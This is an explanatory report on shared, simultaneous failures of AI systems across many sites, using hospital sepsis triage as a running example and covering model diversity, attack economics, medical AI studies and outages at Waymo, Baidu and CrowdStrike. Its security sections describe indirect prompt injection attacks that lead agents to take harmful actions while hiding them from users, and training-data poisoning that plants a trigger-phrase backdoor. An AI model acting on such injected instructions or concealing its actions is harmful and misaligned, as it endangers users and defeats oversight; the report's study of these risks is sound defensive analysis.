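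The result is also consistent with a modest influence, since the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second set of human forecasts began in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and the AI forecasts came from later models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's. A tired nurse might defer much more readily to a triage score.

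Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, the crowd tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models did, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. A human reviewer could therefore make the same errors as a model without having seen its answers. The evidence is weak, because it rests on a correlation across only five subject areas.

### Training models to fail separately

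*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on what causes the errors.

If the dataset lacks a kind of case, training more models on it will not help. Suppose that 1 patient in 10,000 takes a heart drug that masks sepsis. A random sample of 10,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including no such patient, and every model trained on it may then miss sepsis in these patients. The chance falls to 5 per cent with 30,000 records and to 0.1 per cent with about 69,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method removes this need for more data.

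Other errors come from chance events during training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can then help, provided the method is stable. Stability here means that, with the random numbers held fixed, the model would usually give the same answer about a patient even if it had learned from a different sample of records. Let *q* be the chance that one training run gets a particular patient wrong, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different answers. (This ρ is not the correlation coefficient.) If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets:

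chance that all *k* models are wrong ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

With *q* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, three models would all be wrong at most 0.13 per cent of the time, for at least 99 per cent of datasets. But known methods for reaching such stability need a great deal of data. A developer would usually do better to train each model on its own independent dataset. If each of three such models has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about the patient, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent.

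A developer who cannot collect more data can split the existing data between two models. Each model becomes less accurate, but Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves can have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on all the data and used twice. This result assumes that at least one rule the training method can learn makes no errors.

A group of hospitals could apply the idea by giving different patient records to different suppliers. This might achieve less than the theory suggests because many suppliers start from the same pretrained models. Cohen and colleagues leave a full analysis of that case to future work.

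### From benchmark errors to rare failures

Benchmarks can measure only fairly common errors. A model that failed on one question in a million would probably answer every question on a 14,042-question leaderboard correctly, so nobody could tell from the results whether a second model had the same fault. Experiments cannot confirm independence at failure rates that low, and Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that expert argument is too weak to replace them. Benchmark results can therefore give a plant operator good reason not to assume that two models fail independently, but a comparison that finds no correlation between their errors cannot show that they do.

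An engineer also cannot assume that the correlation measured on common errors applies to rare ones. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs separately on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Their score for joint failure rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. Much of that rise comes from running about twice as many edge-case tests, since the score grows with the number of tests. Expressed as an ordinary correlation, the increase is from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. This hints that systems agree more in unusual conditions, but the largest input in a programming contest is very different from a rare emergency at a chemical plant.

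A benchmark also gives every model the same questions, whereas hospitals see different patients on different days, so a weakness shared by their models will usually cause failures at different times. The 60 per cent agreement on Helm therefore does not measure the chance that a second hospital fails when the first one does.

Ordinary benchmarks also leave out cloud outages, bad updates and broken connections to patient records. In the 200-hospital example, running several models on the hospitals' own past cases could show how many of the triage model's mistakes another model would catch, but it would reveal almost nothing about the 1 in 500 chance that triage stops everywhere on the same day.

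## Experiments on security weaknesses that many systems share

The 1 in 500 figure covers only accidental sector-wide triage failures. An attacker can choose when to trigger a failure, rather than leaving it to chance, and can use the same weakness at every site at once. For example, someone who found a way to make the triage model misclassify any patient could use it at all 200 hospitals on the same night.

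### Why a shared component attracts attackers

Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who can strike either a single site or the component that *K* sites share. A single site is worth *v* to the attacker and costs *c* to attack. The shared component is worth *M* for every site that uses it, and attacking it costs *C*, which includes the expected punishment and does not depend on the number of sites. The shared component is the better target when:

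*K* > (*C* − *c* + *v*) / *M*

Suppose a criminal gang can extort £1 million from each hospital it disables. Attacking one hospital costs £200,000. Attacking the shared triage model costs £49.2 million, because the supplier has better security and the police would try harder to catch the culprits. Attacking the shared model is then more profitable than attacking one hospital if more than 50 hospitals use it. Better security at the supplier would raise that threshold. A hostile state that ignored costs would prefer to attack the shared model if more than one hospital used it.

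The result depends on the assumption that the gang's only alternative is to attack one hospital. Attacking all 200 separately, at £200,000 each, would cost £40 million, less than attacking the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to make it much cheaper to attack many targets at once, which would make separate attacks more attractive.

Attackers may also put more effort into a weakness that more sites share. In one version of the model, the chance of an attack rises in proportion to the number of sites. If it were 1 in 1,000 a year with 100 hospitals, it would be 1 in 500 with 200. Each hospital's expected loss from an attack would double, and the sector's would quadruple. Adding hospitals would not change each one's expected loss from an accidental fault, provided a joint failure did the same damage to each hospital.

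Nagaraj and Lee also argue that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst ones. Most attackers want money and choose easy targets, so incident records mostly describe such attacks. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a whole sector would cause the most extreme losses but might not appear in the records. This argument is a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on past incidents, but it does not provide a better estimate.

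### Attacks that work on several models

Buying different models protects a sector against a deliberate attack only if an attack on one model tends to fail on the others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large public test of this, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants tried to mislead AI agents by placing instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails or web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

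The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. Participants eventually succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which success rates were near 100 per cent across many models and settings.

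Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But of the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus, 44 to 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. These rates are not far below the rate for repeating an attack on the model it was made for, which also often failed. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks together worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios.

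These models come from different companies and do not all share weights or a base model. The researchers suspect that the shared weakness comes from how developers train models to follow instructions. If so, a list of each product's components would not reveal it. A second supplier still helps, because 19 to 56 per cent of the attacks that beat Opus failed on the other models, depending on the model. It helps most if the second model is the stronger one.

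The competition's results probably overstate how well attacks transfer in practice. Participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for another. They could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, unlike an outsider attacking a hospital. The results also go out of date quickly. When the researchers reran the attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, including in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

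### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also reach many products through the data their developers train on. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much corrupted data this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

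The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for those models would have meant about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

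Different models can share this weakness if their developers train them on the same poisoned documents. If several triage suppliers use the same public web pages, for example, all their models could respond to the same phrase. A supplier could avoid this by filtering its data. If it removed 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which was too few in the experiment.

The researchers did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training that developers do before release, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In their tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also leave open whether it takes more documents to teach a model more complex behaviour than to make it produce gibberish. An attacker who wanted a triage model to give plausible but wrong scores might therefore need many more documents.

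A hospital would have trouble checking for any of this. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that companies that build on other people's datasets and pretrained models often see little of how those were made, and have no process for measuring the risk they inherit. Attacks can also come through routes other than data. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, and attackers can corrupt shared software, as happened with LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models.

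### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a new model on the output of an existing one. In 2025 researchers discovered that this can pass on traits that do not appear in the output, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A model that had been told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A hidden fault might spread the same way, through training data that looks harmless.

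The effect occurs mainly when both models start from the same base model. Blank and colleagues found that telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that training a copy on numbers the model writes shifts the copy's activity in nearly the same direction. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, so numbers written by one have little of this effect on another.

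Even with the same base, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had none, compared with 9 per cent before training. However, many companies use LoRA to adapt models, so these conditions could easily occur in practice.

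Where the effect occurs, reading the training data may not reveal it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes models that learned from accurate paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 points when the text contradicted the preference. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained chains of models, each on the previous model's output, and the trait was still present in the tenth generation.

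Testing the finished model for a known fault could also miss related faults, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training can strengthen traits related to the original one. Some traits do not transfer at all. In one set of tests in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. The same paper presents a method that can detect and block the transfer.

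Most of this evidence concerns models' favourite animals, a very different trait from a tendency to miss sepsis. Subliminal learning is mainly a risk between products built on the same base model, so a hospital would know which products to check if it knew which base model each supplier used and which models' output each supplier had trained on.

### Repeated flaws in AI-written code

Separate organisations can also acquire the same weaknesses by using AI to write their software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent had a security vulnerability. The models made mistakes at similar rates, and the mistakes were broadly the same. Ghanem attributes this to training on similar public code. If that is right, buying coding assistants from different companies would do little to prevent shared weaknesses.

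Training data may not be the whole explanation. C leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and people often make the same mistakes. The 62 per cent figure would be better evidence about AI if human programmers had done the same tasks. But Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

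*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared AI and human solutions to the same programming problems. The AI solutions used a narrower range of algorithms. The researchers thought this could lead to repeated vulnerabilities across large technology companies, but they did not measure whether it does. The AI code was also more often correct and efficient, so the reduced variety was partly a benefit.

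Two programs with the same type of flaw are not necessarily vulnerable to the same attack, because the flaw may sit in a different place or behind different protections. Many users would be more directly exposed to the same attack if assistants recommended the same non-existent software package to them, since an attacker could publish something harmful under that name. A name invented only once would be of little use to an attacker.

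### AI that finds vulnerabilities

As searching for repeated flaws gets cheaper, they become more dangerous but also easier to remove. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems worked on open-source software without human help. According to Ghanem, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and repaired 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a US policy paper, warns that attackers could exploit such discoveries while hospitals and utilities are still rushing to install repairs.

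Faster searching shortens the life of a hidden flaw, whoever finds it. Suppose that all 200 hospitals use a library with a security flaw, which defenders would take two years to find on average and attackers would take eight. After defenders find it, the hospitals need three months to install the repair. If each side has a constant chance of finding the flaw from day to day, the results are:

| | Attackers find the flaw before defenders do | Attackers find it before the hospitals have installed the repair |
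|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 20 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Both sides search, and hospitals install repairs, ten times faster | 20 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 2 per cent | 5 per cent |

If AI helps both sides equally, the hospitals' risk nearly doubles, because three months is now long compared with the time attackers need. The real risk could be higher, since a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. But developers can search new software for flaws and remove them before releasing it. AI discovery therefore seems likely to favour defenders in new software and attackers in old equipment that operators rarely update.

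Planted flaws may also make defenders' tools look better than they are. Ghanem warns that if the same family of models writes and checks code, the checker may miss the mistakes that the writer tends to make. For example, if the checker misses 30 per cent of the writer's flaws but only 10 per cent of other flaws, three times as many of the writer's flaws get through as would if the two were independent. Ghanem knows of no direct measurement of this effect that covers writing, defending and testing together. Conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs do not share a model's blind spots, but they cover only certain kinds of flaw.

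All these tools search program code, so they could find a bug in the library that runs a triage model, but not a gap in the model's training that makes it miss sepsis.

### From laboratory models to installed systems

None of these experiments tested an installed safety system. Thapa and colleagues describe a general mismatch between security research and conditions in critical infrastructure. Researchers often work offline, with models they can inspect and attackers whose abilities they limit in advance. Operators have to keep old equipment running continuously, cannot see inside the models they buy and have few opportunities to test.

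These differences can make an installed system safer or more vulnerable than a laboratory model. If a triage model can only display a score, misleading instructions in a patient's notes cannot make it send emails or delete records. But a hospital may have to keep using a faulty model for months until its supplier has tested a replacement, whereas a laboratory can retrain the model right away. Most of the experiments used language models, so their results may not apply to the vision system in a vehicle or the controller in a chemical plant.

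The transfer rates measure how often an attack works on another model, not how many sites it would reach. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. If ten operators received the same altered notice, the attack could reach all ten, but it would succeed only where the assistant advised on switching and a person under time pressure accepted the advice.

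## Deployed AI products observed at many sites

An installed product handles different patients at each hospital, runs on settings the hospital chose and gives its results to staff who may ignore them. Laboratory tests leave out most of this. The fullest record of one product at many sites is of a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic Systems, also supplies the electronic records that the system reads. Epic has about 41 per cent of the US inpatient market, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

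### The Epic sepsis model before 2022

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, using the same fixed formula at every hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was right.

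Researchers usually summarise a sepsis prediction model's performance as the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's model scored 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

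The same model did better at some hospitals than at others. Patel and colleagues list results from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. These averages cannot show whether errors coincide, because two hospitals with different average accuracy can still both get worse in the same week.

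When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the model's behaviour shifted at many hospitals within a few weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14 per cent (953 out of 6,634 patients).

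One outside event changed the workload from a shared model across four health systems. Alerts generally increased at large hospitals, while the changes at small ones varied. The figures may overstate how closely the changes at different hospitals coincided, because weeks are counted from the first local case rather than from a single calendar date. More alerts need not mean more errors, since the remaining patients were sicker and the researchers did not measure accuracy. The change was gradual enough for people to react, and Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

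### A second version, trained locally

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees. The original had used antibiotics as a clue to sepsis, although a doctor who prescribes them has often already suspected an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says that the new version addresses this and other problems. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, Epic set the model's structure and inputs, and the group trained it on about 250,000 of its own cases, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals that retrain the model no longer have the same weights, but they still share a design and a supplier.

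The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Most alerts were still false, and the sites differed a good deal:

| Health system | Alert threshold that catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases | Patients above it who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no reliable early score |
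|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Emory | 37 | 25 per cent | 10 per cent |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

Local thresholds affect how a shared product performs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. All four sites share the weakness shown in the last column. During a patient's first hour, the model is unreliable without a blood count, so Epic advises ignoring its scores until the result arrives. The number of patients affected depends on how quickly each hospital runs the test, so the resulting failures are scattered rather than simultaneous.

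Results also depend on how researchers define sepsis and evaluate predictions. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 sepsis cases under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. The model scored 0.89 under the first and 0.94 under the second. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. It scored 0.86 when they used each patient's highest prediction, but only 0.62 when they evaluated predictions hour by hour. The hourly method gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six for the per-patient method.

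A supplier can offer a corrected version of a shared model to all its customers, but only those that install the new version benefit. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Competing products on the same scans

Products are easier to compare in medical imaging, because researchers can run several on the same scans. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. Aidoc's product missed 17 of the bleeds. The other two, whose makers asked to stay anonymous, missed 64 and 68.

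The study's figures allow a comparison between the products' misses and the radiologists', although these totals do not show how often two products missed the same bleed. The radiologists who first read the scans missed 24 bleeds. Aidoc missed seven of those 24, but would have missed about two if its errors had been independent of the radiologists'. One of the anonymous products missed 21, but would have missed about nine on the same assumption. AI and radiologists therefore tended to miss the same bleeds, so the AI caught fewer of the radiologists' mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests.

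The real overlap in missed bleeds may be larger. Järlevi and colleagues counted 3,517 scans as clear without checking them again because both radiologists and all three products had found no bleeding. The study therefore could not detect a bleed that everyone missed, which is the most important error when looking for a shared weakness. If one in 1,000 of those scans contained a bleed, that would add three or four to the seven that Aidoc and the first radiologist both missed.

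Other imaging studies also suggest that products overlook similar things. The two widely used lung scan products in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (2026) missed 13 and 14 per cent of nodules. Most of the missed nodules were faint and hazy, a type more likely to be cancerous than solid ones. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), all three products found fewer lesions as the lesions became harder to see. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) reports that a product for detecting neck fractures had 15 misses, seven of which were among the 25 cases on which two radiologists had disagreed. Those 25 made up only about 8 per cent of all cases.

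Different products seem to share fewer false alarms than missed cases. In Stockholm, 85 of one product's 110 false detections were on a membrane between the halves of the brain or the veins beside it, while the other two products each made that mistake seven times. A second product may therefore be better at filtering out the first one's false alarms than at catching the cases the first one misses.

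### When every commercial service fails the same person

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, asked how often every service on the market gets the same case wrong. They used an audit, covering 2020 to 2022, of services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services recognised facial expressions, spoken commands, or whether a piece of text was positive or negative. For each task, the auditors gave the same examples to three services. On all 11 datasets, the three were wrong together more often than independence predicts. Four of the datasets show how widely the results vary:

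| Dataset | Error rates of the three services (per cent) | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Observed ÷ expected | Best service's errors that both others repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (ExpW) | 27, 35, 38 | 18 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 5 | 67 per cent |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 14, 22, 48 | 4.3 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 3 | 32 per cent |
| Spoken commands (Fluent) | 1.9, 2.5, 8.1 | 1 per cent | 0.004 per cent | About 260 | 53 per cent |
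| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5, 1.5, 4.3 | 0.2 per cent | 0.001 per cent | About 200 | 13 per cent |

The ratio of observed to expected failures is a poor guide to how useful a backup would be. The ratio is about 40 times higher for spoken digits than for facial expressions, mainly because errors on digits are rare. But when the best digit service failed, at least one other service nearly always worked, whereas for two-thirds of the best expression service's errors, no other service on the market worked.

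Some examples are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap. For one set of faces, the audit included ten people's opinions of each image, and all three services failed more often on images where those people disagreed. They also failed on some images that nearly everyone found clear. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared data or components caused those failures, because the companies disclose too little about their systems.

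Improvements to one service did little to help the people whom every service failed. When a service improved, errors that both its rivals also made were 27 per cent of those it could have corrected but, on average, only 10 per cent of those it did correct. One Amazon update fixed 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones. A regulator that tracked only each product's accuracy would have seen progress and missed that the number of shared failures had not changed.

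Human experts can share errors too. Two dermatologists and two well-known AI models assessed 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs were wrong together more often than expected from independent errors, and the excess was larger for the dermatologists. When both dermatologists were right, the models were wrong together about as often as expected. For the darkest skin, however, both models failed at a rate 8.2 percentage points above that expected from independent errors, and the dermatologists' joint errors showed no such pattern.

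*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions rather than test examples, using records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Ten per cent of people who applied for four jobs received a negative recommendation for all four. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 42 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, but for 330 days pymetrics reused each applicant's results from a set of online games, so even different models used much the same data about each person. Two hospitals' models could make correlated errors in the same way if both used the same faulty patient record.

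Bommasani, Bana and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to reject, and the results would look close to independent whether or not the firms shared software. The hiring records also don't measure how good the applicants were, so some repeated rejections may have been correct. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm makes someone more likely to be rejected everywhere.

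Both studies count people whom every service fails, but a hospital regulator also needs to know how many sites fail in the same week.

### Data for estimating the correlation

None of these studies gives the correlation ρ between sites, which determines how far a group of hospitals spreads its risk. An outsider could estimate it from weekly counts of the patients whom the product missed at each hospital. First, add up the variances of the individual hospitals' counts. Then divide the variance of the weekly total for all *N* hospitals by that sum, and call the result *R*. By the formula for the variance of a total:

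ρ = (*R* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

Suppose each of 200 hospitals has a variance of 4, so the variances sum to 800, and the weekly total has a variance of 8,800. Then *R* is 8,800/800 = 11 and ρ is about 0.05, so the 200 hospitals spread risk only as well as about 18 independent ones.

A flu season could produce the same correlation by filling every hospital with difficult cases. An outside observer would therefore need to adjust for the number of patients and how ill they were, and compare the results with the same counts from hospitals using a different product. If the correlation ρ were 0.05 between hospitals using the product and 0.04 between those hospitals and non-users, most of the correlation would come from shared conditions. The records should also give each site's version, alert threshold and update dates, so that hospitals on Epic's old and new versions can be compared.

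Missed cases are the hardest to count. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that includes only patients for whom doctors ordered tests and antibiotics, so their data leave out cases that both the model and the doctors missed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue more generally that plausible errors come to look like normal work, though they offer no measurements. Hospitals could find some missed cases by having clinicians review a random sample of patients without alerts, using one definition of sepsis and without seeing the model's scores.

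Privacy need not stop health systems from pooling their findings. The four in the Epic study each analysed their own patients and pooled only the results, and they could pool weekly counts the same way. Access to vendors' data is less certain. Pymetrics gave researchers its records and agreed to let them publish without its approval, but the researchers fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

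Even complete records would mainly show how errors are correlated in ordinary weeks. In the 200-hospital example, ten years of records would have a 98 per cent chance of not including the common fault. An analyst using records without it would estimate ρ as close to zero, when the correct value is 0.995.

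## Incidents in which many systems failed at once

Ten years of hospital records would probably not include a sector-wide triage failure, so evidence about such failures has to come from other systems that have failed together. In five incidents between 2024 and 2026, robotaxis stopped together in two cities, a security update crashed millions of computers, attackers corrupted a popular AI library, and a government order cut off access to two of the most capable AI models.

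### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis all run the same driving software and share a confirmation service, which a car can use to check uncertain decisions. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, nearly a third of the local utility's customers.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout. Some cars requested confirmation before crossing, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting on streets that were already jammed. Fortune described some cars that put on their hazard lights and failed to cross,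 and others that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo did not say how many cars stopped or for how long, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 crossings.

Waiting for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had adopted the procedure as a precaution in its early days and had not updated it for the size of its current fleet. When the procedure failed, the company paused the service and had its cars pull over and park. It then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion or blocking emergency vehicles.

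Afterwards, Waymo began updating every car with more information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans. The update should shorten the queue for confirmation, but it may also remove some checks that could catch mistakes. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car in the fleet will have the same fault.

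### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 500 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to TechRadar. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of them stopped in the road and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. That would be at least a fifth of a fleet of 500. The rest may have kept driving or been off the road.

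The cars' fallback was to stop where they were, which left some on an elevated highway. EVMagz reports that police began receiving emergency calls at about 9 p.m. and helped passengers out, and that nobody was hurt. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some passengers were stranded for hours.

Police initially blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating the cause. Apollo Go's customer service staff told local media that the problem was linked to the network, but City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a representative who claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction. Baidu itself had made no statement. These early accounts leave open whether the cars were working normally and stopped because they lost contact with a central service, or whether the driving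 software itself failed. A backup connection would help only in the first case.

China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The suspension also held back companies whose cars had not failed, and share prices fell across the Chinese robotaxi industry. A robotaxi company therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' reliability even if it shares no software with them. Wang argues that system-wide failures may be harder for operators to deal with than isolated accidents, because most operators have yet to make a steady profit.

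### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-measured of the five incidents was the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve a fault in a learned model. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computers. The company regularly sends all the sensors small files with instructions for recognising new methods of attack. One of these files crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

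The outage happened because the file relied on 21 inputs but the sensor's code supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). The mismatch came from a feature that CrowdStrike had added in February 2024, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. It did no harm for about five months because no file used the missing input until July, so customers could not have learned of the fault from those months without a crash. CrowdStrike's own checking program had approved the July file.

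A faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed computers and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. Restarting the computers did not help, because each restart loaded the same file and caused another crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing too early to download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Since the number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, the second figure is close to a full recovery. Both figures include sensors that never crashed, so they overstate the speed of repairs. If half the sensors had crashed, for example, 3 per cent still offline would mean that 6 per cent of the crashed computers were still waiting for repair after five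 days.

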